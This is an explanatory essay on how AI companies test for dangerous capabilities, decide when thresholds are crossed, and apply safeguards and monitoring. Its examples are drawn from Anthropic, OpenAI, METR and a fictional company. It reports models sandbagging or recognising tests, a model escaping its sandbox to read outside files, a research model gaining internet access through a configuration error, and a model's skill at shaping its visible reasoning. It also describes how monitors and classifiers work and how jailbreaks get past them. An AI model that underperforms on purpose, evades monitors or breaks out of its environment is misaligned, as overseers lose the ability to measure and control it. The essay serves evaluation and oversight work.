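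Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models may therefore have made little difference, or they may have more than doubled a novice's chance of success.

This result does not rule out a risk, even from the models of 2025. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The work proved much harder than expected, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

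A positive result would also have had limits, because the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project, as a real attacker would. Estimating the real-world effect of such a result still requires a forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

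### Why trial results come late

Anthropic says it supported an extensive wet-lab trial but that the results remain ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It doesn't name the trial, but it probably means the one described above. Hong and colleagues thank Anthropic staff, among many others, for help with that trial's design and operation. The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation funded it.

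Four new frontier models launched during the trial, according to METR, one of whose researchers helped lead it. Participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model now is the one in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

A team of four spent over a year on the trial, of which only eight weeks were in the laboratory. The rest of the work included designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure for LAB-Bench, and METR considers skilled staff a greater constraint than money. Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, which is too short for a trial of this kind.

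METR therefore proposes to run trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year and with several models at once. Companies would go on using quick tests for each model, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests. If a trial revealed a problem, the company could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. This only works if a few months of extra risk are tolerable and the company can still control the model, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

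Late results can still be useful. Before this trial, experts disagreed about how well novices would do without AI, and researchers now have a measured baseline to compare later models against. The trial also showed that some expectations were wrong, including a prediction by experts and experienced forecasters that 27% of the people with models would complete the core tasks.

### Elicitation and the false all-clear

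A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried at least as hard as a determined attacker would to get the model to perform at its best.

The first obstacle is that a model may refuse to answer a question about viruses and score nothing, even if it could have answered correctly. Anthropic therefore runs its biology tests partly on a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training to refuse harmful requests. Testers can then use chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers.

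Another basic technique is best-of-N, in which testers have the model try a task several times and keep the best attempt. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An attacker who can recognise a good answer could use the same technique.

In Anthropic's RNA task, models normally have two hours to work. In an extended version, Anthropic gave them 24 hours, twice as much text to work with and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure with the extra time and material.

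Weak elicitation does the most damage to tests meant to rule out an ability. In the Northlake example, 19 of the 20 dangerous models passed the exam. Suppose hurried testers skip the step-by-step prompting, and only ten of the dangerous models pass, along with 24 of the 80 harmless ones. Now 66 models fail and are cleared, including ten dangerous ones. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous has risen from one in 41 to about one in seven, and testers could not detect the change from the score alone.

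Software faults can have a similar effect. While testing Mythos 5, Anthropic discovered that errors in tool use had affected its earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected scores differed only slightly, but nobody had noticed the problem when Anthropic released Opus 4.8.

In trials with people, the participants have to draw out the model's abilities, and they may not be good at it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored novices who had help from the same kind of model. In the laboratory trial, participants had four hours of training in how to use models, but 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so practice alone may not be enough. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst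 case.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed some of these basics in the first year under its own policy. Some of its tests had lacked techniques such as best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting. It had completed its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and in one area it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer its policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

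The late tests and the missing techniques are related, because good elicitation takes time. Anthropic said the three extra days had allowed better elicitation, and it doubled the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval is reasonable if models improve slowly, but more improvement could go unobserved between tests.

### How often to test and how large a buffer to leave

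A safety buffer has to be larger than the improvement that could happen before the company next tests and responds. In November 2026, METR estimated that the length of task AI models can complete, measured by how long it would take a skilled human, doubles about every 3.6 months. The estimate comes mostly from software tasks. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six.

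Suppose Northlake sets its threshold at tasks that take a skilled person 25 hours and its alarm at tasks that take ten hours, a buffer of 2.5 times. In January, its best model is just below the alarm. If Northlake tests again in April, it will find a model that can do 18-hour tasks, and the alarm will go off while the model is still below the threshold. If it waits until July, the model will have reached about 32 hours and passed the threshold unnoticed.

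Even the three-month schedule may be too slow. If Northlake needs two months after the alarm to prepare its safeguards and keeps improving the model during that time, five months pass in total. Task length grows 2.6 times over those five months, to about 26 hours, so the model crosses the threshold shortly before the safeguards are ready. Northlake could test more often, lower the alarm or prepare the safeguards in advance. METR recommends preparing them in advance, since filters for dangerous biology probably took software teams months to develop.

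The calculation also assumes that abilities improve smoothly, but they can jump suddenly in a new model. Testing several versions during training, as Anthropic now does, reduces the chance of a surprise. A company may also want a larger margin in case users later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities than its own testers did.

Anthropic's old sixfold buffer can't be compared directly with these figures because it was measured in effective compute, which combines computing power and better methods. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year, or about 2.4-fold in three months and 5.9-fold in six. If the timing of tests depended only on the time elapsed, growth over a six-month interval would use up almost the whole buffer.

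Measuring a buffer in effective compute helps because a company knows roughly how much computing power it is about to use. But no fixed rate converts effective compute into skill at virology, and a sixfold increase might barely change one ability while pushing another past its threshold. To establish the buffer, testers would have to predict how a model's score would change with six times the effective compute. Anthropic admitted that it had no technique for doing this confidently, so it relied on rough predictions and argued that these were acceptable as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale.

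### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish between them. Suppose Northlake's harmless models improve until 76 of the 80 pass the exam, along with 19 of the 20 dangerous ones. Then 19 of the 95 models that pass are dangerous. That is one in five, the same proportion as among all 100 models, so Northlake learns nothing from a pass about whether a model is dangerous.

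The Virology Capabilities Test seems close to this point when used to compare Anthropic's models. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After a technical update, the order reversed, with Opus 5 scoring 0.55 and Mythos 5 scoring 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful.

Tests of AI research are even more saturated. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tasks, so Anthropic did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience working with the model and on measures of how fast its own research is progressing. This evidence is closer to what the threshold describes, but outsiders can't easily check it, and Anthropic has withheld many of the measures from its public reports.

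Replacing a saturated test with a harder one helps for a while. METR notes that models seem to beat most new tests within months, which makes the tests more expensive than they look. As the automated tests become less useful for ruling out abilities, the verdict depends more on the slower tests with people.

### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues warn that models can increasingly tell tests from real use, which affects tests of ability and tests of behaviour differently. In a test of ability, a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In a test of behaviour, such as whether it would sabotage its developer's work, a model can pass by behaving well only while it thinks it is being tested. Good elicitation gives less protection against this, because testers can't be sure that the model is cooperating.

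In the biology tests, Anthropic found that the helpful-only versions of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous tasks, or considered doing so. It concluded that this did not significantly affect its results, and its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

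Models can also exploit flaws in a test. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 used a weakness in its sealed-off environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but a model that finds answers this way in a test of ability could get a score that overstates its skill.

Evaluators can look for sandbagging by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this only works if the model writes down what it is doing. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

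## Who declares a threshold crossed, and on what evidence

Test results alone rarely establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. Someone has to weigh, for example, a high exam score against an inconclusive trial and decide. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the people who decide work for the company that built the model.

### Who decides and who can overrule them

At OpenAI, staff compile a model's automated test results into a Capabilities Report. For each test, the company has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study such as a laboratory trial. The group also considers how reliable the tests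 were, so its finding doesn't follow automatically from the scores.

OpenAI's advisory group can't block a launch, and the company says explicitly that the group has no power to "filibuster". The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and makes the final decision, with or without its advice. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from the leadership. A member worried about a launch would have to persuade the chief executive or the board to stop it. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so a disagreement with the leadership might become known inside the company.

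Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, currently co-founder Sam McCandlish, is the executive in charge of carrying out its policy. From October 2024 until February 2026, the policy left the final determination to this officer and the chief executive. They had to share a decision to go ahead with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but didn't need the trust's consent.

The trust's power is mostly indirect. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, the trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove a majority of its directors. They could therefore change the board that oversees the chief executive, but they don't rule on individual models. Since April 2026, they have also been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. The seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes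 on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Google DeepMind has described its arrangements less precisely. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it gave three internal councils as examples of bodies that might approve its response to an alert: its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. An outsider can't tell from this list which council would decide a particular case or who could overrule it.

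### How sure a company has to be

A company can wait to declare a threshold crossed until it has shown that the model has the ability, or it can declare the threshold crossed as soon as it cannot rule the ability out. The same evidence can lead to opposite verdicts under these two standards. In the invented Northlake trial, nine of 20 novices succeeded with the model Wren's help and three of 20 without it. That result did not show that Wren was dangerous, but it did not rule it out either, so the threshold would count as crossed only under the second standard.

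Both standards are vague until someone specifies how likely a crossing has to be. Nobody can rule out an ability with certainty, so taken literally, "cannot be ruled out" would apply to every model. OpenAI's framework gives no probability and refers instead to a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

Decision theory offers a way to choose a number. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, which includes a delayed launch, engineers' time and refused requests from harmless users. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, which is the harm done because a dangerous model went out without the right safeguards. If the company acts, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because acting is a mistake only if the model is harmless. If it doesn't act, its expected loss is *p* × *M*. Acting is better when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*,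 which is the same as saying:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act when the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

The previous section imagined 100 Northlake models, 20 of them dangerous. Only one of the 41 models that failed the easy exam was dangerous (2.4%), so Northlake could release any of them with ordinary protections. Among the models that passed the exam, 32% were dangerous, so Northlake should add safeguards to all of them even though most were harmless. Six of the 84 models that failed the harder laboratory test were dangerous (7.1%), so failing that test would not be enough to clear a model. If Northlake instead waited until a crossing was more likely than not, it would act only on models that passed the laboratory test.

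The required probability depends on how disruptive the response is. If Northlake has already built its safeguards and a miss would do 100 times as much damage as a false alarm, it should switch them on at about 1%. If the response is a long pause and a false alarm would do as much damage as a miss, it should wait until the probability reaches 50%. Less disruptive steps should therefore come earlier than more disruptive ones. OpenAI does some of this by starting work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before making any formal determination.

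A company that follows the rule will also raise many false alarms. When the probability is just above 4.8%, about 95% of alarms will be false. Staff and customers may lose patience with the rule, even though false alarms at this rate don't mean it is wrong.

### Anthropic's biological weapons decision in May 2025

Anthropic had to make this kind of choice before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and its earlier models had needed only ASL-2. The stricter ASL-3 safeguards were for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons.

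Under the policy at the time, Anthropic had to establish that a model was unlikely to have reached the threshold, so doubt was a reason to apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic had been able to establish this for its earlier models but decided that it no longer could for Opus 4. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards without determining that the model had reached the threshold, and said it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below it.

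Caution was easier because the safeguards were affordable. Anthropic had published outline plans for them seven months earlier and later said it had been able to put them in place at reasonable cost. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) still describes work across many departments, from engineers fitting filters into the company's products to staff handling customers' complaints about wrongly blocked requests. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, is unsure whether the goal deserved all the energy it received.

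Anthropic also had to decide whether its new safeguards were good enough, and it wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it thought they were. Karnofsky worked on that report and found that gathering the evidence in one place exposed weak points. The report also influenced later decisions. When someone proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

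More than nine months after activating the safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, and the laboratory trial described in the previous section had not settled the question. The safeguards stayed on. Anthropic had also expected that when a threshold was crossed, it would have evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act too. In February 2026, it acknowledged that its own uncertainty had made its case to outsiders weak.

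A company is in what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone" when it can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot yet convince a broad audience that the risk is high. Karnofsky thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a company would cross early enough to prevent harm but late enough for the evidence to alarm governments.

To see why the gap can be so wide, suppose Northlake acts when it thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, but a sceptical government wants to be 80% sure before it restricts the whole industry. The evidence would have to raise the odds of danger from 1:19 to 4:1, a 76-fold increase. Dangerous models passed Northlake's harder laboratory test 70% of the time and harmless ones 2.5% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds by 28. That is strong evidence by any normal standard, but it would raise a 5% probability only to about 60%,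 and the real trials have been much less decisive.

A verdict can also depend on how the threshold is worded. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its models might give significant help to the attackers covered by its threshold for new weapons, but did not meet the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that Anthropic had changed the threshold since its previous report, so that a model must replace scarce experts rather than give significant help. Under the earlier wording, from February, the same finding might have counted as a crossing, or at least as a failure to rule one out, so the two verdicts are hard to compare.

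### Anthropic's AI research threshold in 2026

Anthropic had even less evidence for the AI research threshold. Its clearest tests were saturated, so it relied largely on its own staff and internal records.

On 10 February, Anthropic determined, with the doubts described earlier, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. The threshold then concerned automating an entry-level researcher's work. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic published a report on those risks anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. When the required response is a document, a company can avoid much of the argument over whether a model crossed the threshold by writing the document either way.

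Two weeks later, in its first full risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the evidence was inadequate. The evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

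From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. Its own later tests of Opus 4.6 reassured it, as did the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also supplied non-public material, including some results from its internal monitoring for signs of faster research. METR recommended that Anthropic report more evidence of this kind, which can show a change before finished models do.

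The next risk report, in August, covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. One of them, called Model 2, appeared to be more powerful than the company's best public model, and Anthropic did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By then, the main question was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic said publicly that its research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The news site SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident in this assessment than before.

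The private version of the report was more doubtful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that a true figure above two seemed "plausible".

METR spent from 12 August to 29 October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. It calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's early indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is indeed less than two, but only by 1.5%, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

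No available measurement can distinguish a 1.97-fold increase in the pace of AI improvement from a twofold one. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Their main analysis, which used a score combining many benchmarks, gave 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

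It was also hard to say how much of the speed-up came from AI, which matters because Anthropic's threshold excludes a doubling that comes mainly from more staff or chips. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI by October, but called this a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but that figure measures personal productivity, which can rise much faster than the pace of progress.

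In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

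The July verdict therefore depends on the burden of proof. If the threshold counts as crossed only when a crossing is more likely than not, Anthropic was right to say that it had not been crossed. If it counts as crossed when the company can't rule that out, the standard Anthropic used for biological weapons in 2025, then Anthropic's own private report was enough to show that it had been crossed. Anthropic required more proof to declare a crossing for AI research, even though its evidence there was weaker.

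**November.** Anthropic's determination changed while it was preparing to sell its shares. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the relevant passage in its filings with the American securities regulator:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
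- On 10 November, it said that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

The day before the final version, Anthropic published test results for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and said it was uncertain but did not think the model had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall direction. The policy allows a determination based on what the company "will observe or expect".

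A forecast can trigger the response in time, as the section on thresholds explained, but outsiders have very little information to check this one against. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

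Ajeya Cotra of METR had already reached a similar conclusion from METR's report and the text of the policy. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cotra as saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. This doesn't contradict the more hesitant view of Cotra's colleagues, who were judging the position in July, before three more months of progress.

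### Why a company may avoid declaring a crossing

Karnofsky argues that the old version of Anthropic's policy made it harder to judge honestly whether a model had crossed a threshold. The policy set higher thresholds for substantially helping moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for dramatically accelerating AI research. Many people understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves once a model reached either threshold. Karnofsky saw no way to provide this in time without slowing down drastically or pausing, possibly for years. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore badly damage the company, and Karnofsky thought it would bring little public benefit because rivals would carry on and the evidence would be too ambiguous to alarm anyone else.

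Karnofsky writes that the result was an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and also to declare that safeguards were on track. Karnofsky doesn't think that Anthropic made unreasonable calls. But if a company can expect a ruinous response whenever it declares a threshold crossed, its staff have a reason to keep finding grounds for not declaring it.

The formula for acting shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose again that a false alarm costs Northlake one unit and a miss costs society 20. Northlake bears the full cost of a false alarm, but it might bear only a tenth of the cost of a miss, or two units, through lawsuits and lost customers. Judging by its own interests, it would act only if it was more than 33% sure, instead of 4.8%. If the response were a pause, and a false alarm therefore cost ten units, society would want Northlake to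 act above 33%, but Northlake's own interests would favour waiting until it was 83% sure.

Karnofsky has direct knowledge of these discussions, and admitting that such pressure existed does not make Anthropic look good. However, Karnofsky also led the policy rewrite, and this argument supports the change. Nobody outside the company can see the decisions that the pressure might have influenced.

The events of 2025 and 2026 fit the claim but don't prove it. Anthropic acted on weak evidence in May 2025, when the safeguards were manageable and nearly ready. In November 2026, it declared that it had met its AI research threshold, nine months after it had removed the implied promise to pause. Removing that promise may have made the declaration easier, but the evidence of acceleration had also become stronger, METR had just spent 11 weeks examining the company's data, and American law makes companies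 liable for misleading investors when they sell shares.

Declaring this threshold crossed may have had commercial appeal. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's core plan is for AI to improve itself, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An investor who accepts that plan could take a doubling of progress as good news. Telling investors that a model can help people make biological weapons has no similar benefit. The November determination is therefore a poor guide to what a company would do when crossing a threshold is only bad news.

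Even if Karnofsky is right about the pressure, a company should not necessarily choose a milder response. Suppose a strict response prevents 90% of the harm from a dangerous model, but the company admits to only 30% of its crossings, so the policy prevents 27% of the harm. A milder response that prevents 40% of the harm, from a company that admits to 80% of its crossings, does slightly better at 32%. But if an outside reviewer could raise the rate of admission under the strict policy from 30% to 60%, that policy would prevent 54%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the argument for milder responses depends partly on how much a reviewer could raise the rate of admission.

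### What outside reviewers can correct

In its two reviews of Anthropic's AI research sections, METR caught a missing survey answer counted as a "no", a weak survey used to support a strong conclusion, and an estimate of nearly two described as less than two. All three made the situation look more reassuring than the evidence justified. Karnofsky's argument would predict errors in that direction, but three examples can't establish a motive, and carelessness could explain the miscounted answer.

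A reviewer can also say how uncertain a verdict is. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the threshold had not been met, but that it was less confident of this than before. METR's review went further and said it was plausible that the threshold had been crossed, although most of the researchers involved leaned toward thinking it had not. Readers still have to guess the probability. If a company had to publish its probability that a threshold had been crossed, and the probability at which it would act, readers would have something definite to dispute.

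But reviewers depend on the company for their evidence. To avoid helping other developers speed up, Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative for its October assessment. METR could tell readers where the redactions mattered, but it couldn't show them the redacted material. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. McCandlish also agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

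METR had much less access when it reviewed another part of the August report, on the risk of models acting against their developers. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, which is reassuring about this review. But when a company can veto publication, the public may see the favourable reviews and never learn that an unfavourable one existed.

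Reviews also arrive late. METR published its view of the July models nearly four months after the date it was assessing. By then, Anthropic had released a newer model and was about to release another. A review that late can't stop a mistaken determination from taking effect, though it can improve the next one.

The company still decides whether a threshold has been crossed. METR could say that a crossing was plausible but had no power to declare one. Anthropic's trust comes closest to an independent body with some authority over the process, since it can request a review and its trustees have no financial stake in the outcome. The trust had not requested a review when The Next Web reported on the August findings.

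## What the response consists of

After a company declares a threshold crossed, its response may range from adding a filter to stopping work on new models. These measures vary widely in cost, and each addresses only some dangers. A promise of "safeguards" therefore means little until the company specifies which ones it will use and how well they must work.

### From filters to halted training

A customer can misuse a dangerous model, a thief can copy its weights, or the model can do harm on its own. Filters and account checks are usually the cheapest response, and they mainly address misuse by customers. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds classifiers, which are separate AI models that score messages for danger and can block them. OpenAI also lists identity checks, which make misuse easier to trace and stop banned users from returning with new accounts. A thief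 who has the weights can remove most of these protections.

One misuse safeguard, filtering dangerous material out of the training data, might still work after a model is stolen. A thief would have to find the missing material and train the model on it. The research organisation GovAI includes this safeguard in *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, its survey of current practice.

Restricting access costs more because it turns customers away. The company offers the model's most dangerous abilities only to users it has vetted, so fewer people can misuse them. Vaccine researchers, for example, could get answers that the ordinary filters would block. But an approved user may be untrustworthy or have an account stolen, and vetting does not protect the model's weights.

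The security needed to protect a model's weights depends on who might try to steal them. METR's comparison of 12 frameworks quotes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, which recommends security level 2 for models that cross its biological or cyber thresholds. It recommends level 3 for a model that accelerates AI research and level 4 for one that automates it, but says the whole field would have to adopt level 4 together. Even perfect security would not stop a customer from getting dangerous help through the product itself. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights, by training another model on the first model's written reasoning. xAI's framework includes measures against this.

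Monitoring of internal use covers both the model itself and staff who might misuse it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. If an alert suggests that a model has broken through a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

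OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The monitoring can't stop an outsider from stealing the weights, and it may miss a model that hides its actions.

Delaying a release prevents all misuse by customers while the delay lasts and gives the company time to build more permanent safeguards. However, the company loses sales, the weights can still be stolen, and staff may already be using the model.

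Halting training is usually the most disruptive response, and the only one that keeps a model from becoming more capable. OpenAI halted part of its training at least twice in 2026. The first halt lasted two weeks. The second began on 20 September, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and ended on 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A halt doesn't make existing models safer or affect rivals.

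This order of cost is only approximate. A two-week halt is much cheaper than security that could keep out a determined government.

### Why some responses begin before release

A safeguard has to be in place before the danger it addresses can arise. Customers can't misuse a model until they have access, so filters aren't needed until launch, but a thief could steal the model before then. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a rule that reflects this difference. If it can't achieve the necessary protection against misuse, it restricts deployment, and if it can't achieve the necessary security, it pauses further development of the model's capabilities.

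OpenAI's two capability levels work similarly. At the High level for biology, the company requires safeguards against misuse, along with security controls, before outside release. At the High level for cyberattack, it also requires protection against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, before large-scale internal use. OpenAI is concerned that a model able to get around technical restrictions and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

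For AI research, the High level requires only security controls. Misuse filters would help little, because the main user of an automated AI researcher would be OpenAI itself. The company treats this level as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the larger investments needed for the Critical level.

Safeguards for the Critical level have to start during development because a model with Critical cyber abilities could cause a catastrophe if it were stolen or escaped even once, and either could happen before launch. The requirement also covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the level. Their weights would be worth stealing as soon as training produced the ability.

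### The ASL-3 standard

The ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic activated for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 cover release and security. The company published the requirements in its policy and also published a non-binding plan for meeting them.

The deployment half of the standard required protection against persistent attempts at misuse. In the text METR quotes, Anthropic had to map the ways an attacker could misuse the model and build several layers of defence. Its red team then had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" seriously dangerous help. Anthropic also had to fix new jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) before they meaningfully increased the risk, and specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was still working well enough.

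In its October 2024 plan, Anthropic described four layers:

- **Access controls** keep the standard safeguards for most users, but allow adjustments for vetted partners with a beneficial purpose.
- **Real-time classifiers** check requests and answers, updating their score while the model is still writing.
- **Slower monitoring** examines conversations afterwards, when a more thorough analysis won't keep the customer waiting.
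- **Jailbreak response** finds new ways around the defences, through monitoring or rewards for people who report them, and retrains the classifiers to catch them.

For the slower monitoring, Anthropic suggested that a cheap model could scan everything and pass suspicious conversations to a stronger one. Suppose Northlake, the fictional company from earlier sections, handles ten million conversations a day, of which ten are dangerous. Its cheap model catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless conversations, or about 10,000 a day. If the stronger model dismisses 99% of those false alarms, people have about 100 harmless conversations a day to check. The stronger model reads only about 0.1% of the traffic, but it never sees the dangerous conversation that the cheap model missed.

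Layers work best when they fail for different reasons. Three layers that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 0.8% if their failures were unrelated (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but still 20% if the same attacks got past all three.

The security half of the standard was meant to protect the weights from most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use untargeted methods. Anthropic planned to let employees run only approved software, plant fake model weights to detect intruders, and sweep its offices for surveillance devices. Access to the real weights would be temporary, and anyone who needed it would have to give a reason, confirm their identity with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval.

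Companies can weaken a response without changing the threshold that triggers it. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard had always excluded theft of model weights by insiders working for a highly sophisticated state attacker. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated the standard, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It called this a minor revision, but skilled employees are among the people best placed to steal weights.

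Under ASL-3, Anthropic pays for the computing power to check conversations and for staff to investigate alerts. Customers with harmless questions sometimes get no answer, and access procedures take up researchers' time. Anthropic considered this burden reasonable, but it didn't take that view of the stricter levels it had planned, which it removed from its policy in February 2026.

### Four things to settle in advance

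A response binds a company only if the company's framework specifies the safeguard, how well it must work, who certifies that it works, and what happens if it isn't ready. If any of these is missing, the company has to decide it later, probably when it has a finished model ready to release.

Northlake's biological rule specifies only part of the response. It allows user access only if determined people fail to get dangerous guidance from the model, so Northlake can't launch the model without working safeguards. The rule also requires enough security that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal the weights, but it doesn't say what Northlake must do if its security falls short. Northlake might stop training, delete the weights, or carry on while it improves its network.

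"Determined people fail" is also a loose standard. Suppose Northlake's red team makes 100 independent attempts to break the safeguards and every one fails. The true success rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate 100 attempts in a row would all fail about one time in 20. An attacker who tried 50 times at that rate would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A useful standard would specify how many attempts the safeguards must withstand and how skilled the attackers must be.

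The table applies the four elements to the frameworks of the three companies discussed most in earlier sections. Anthropic's entry describes version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced, and Google DeepMind's describes version 3.0, which that company has since updated.

| Response | Safeguard | Standard of adequacy | Who certifies | Default if not ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
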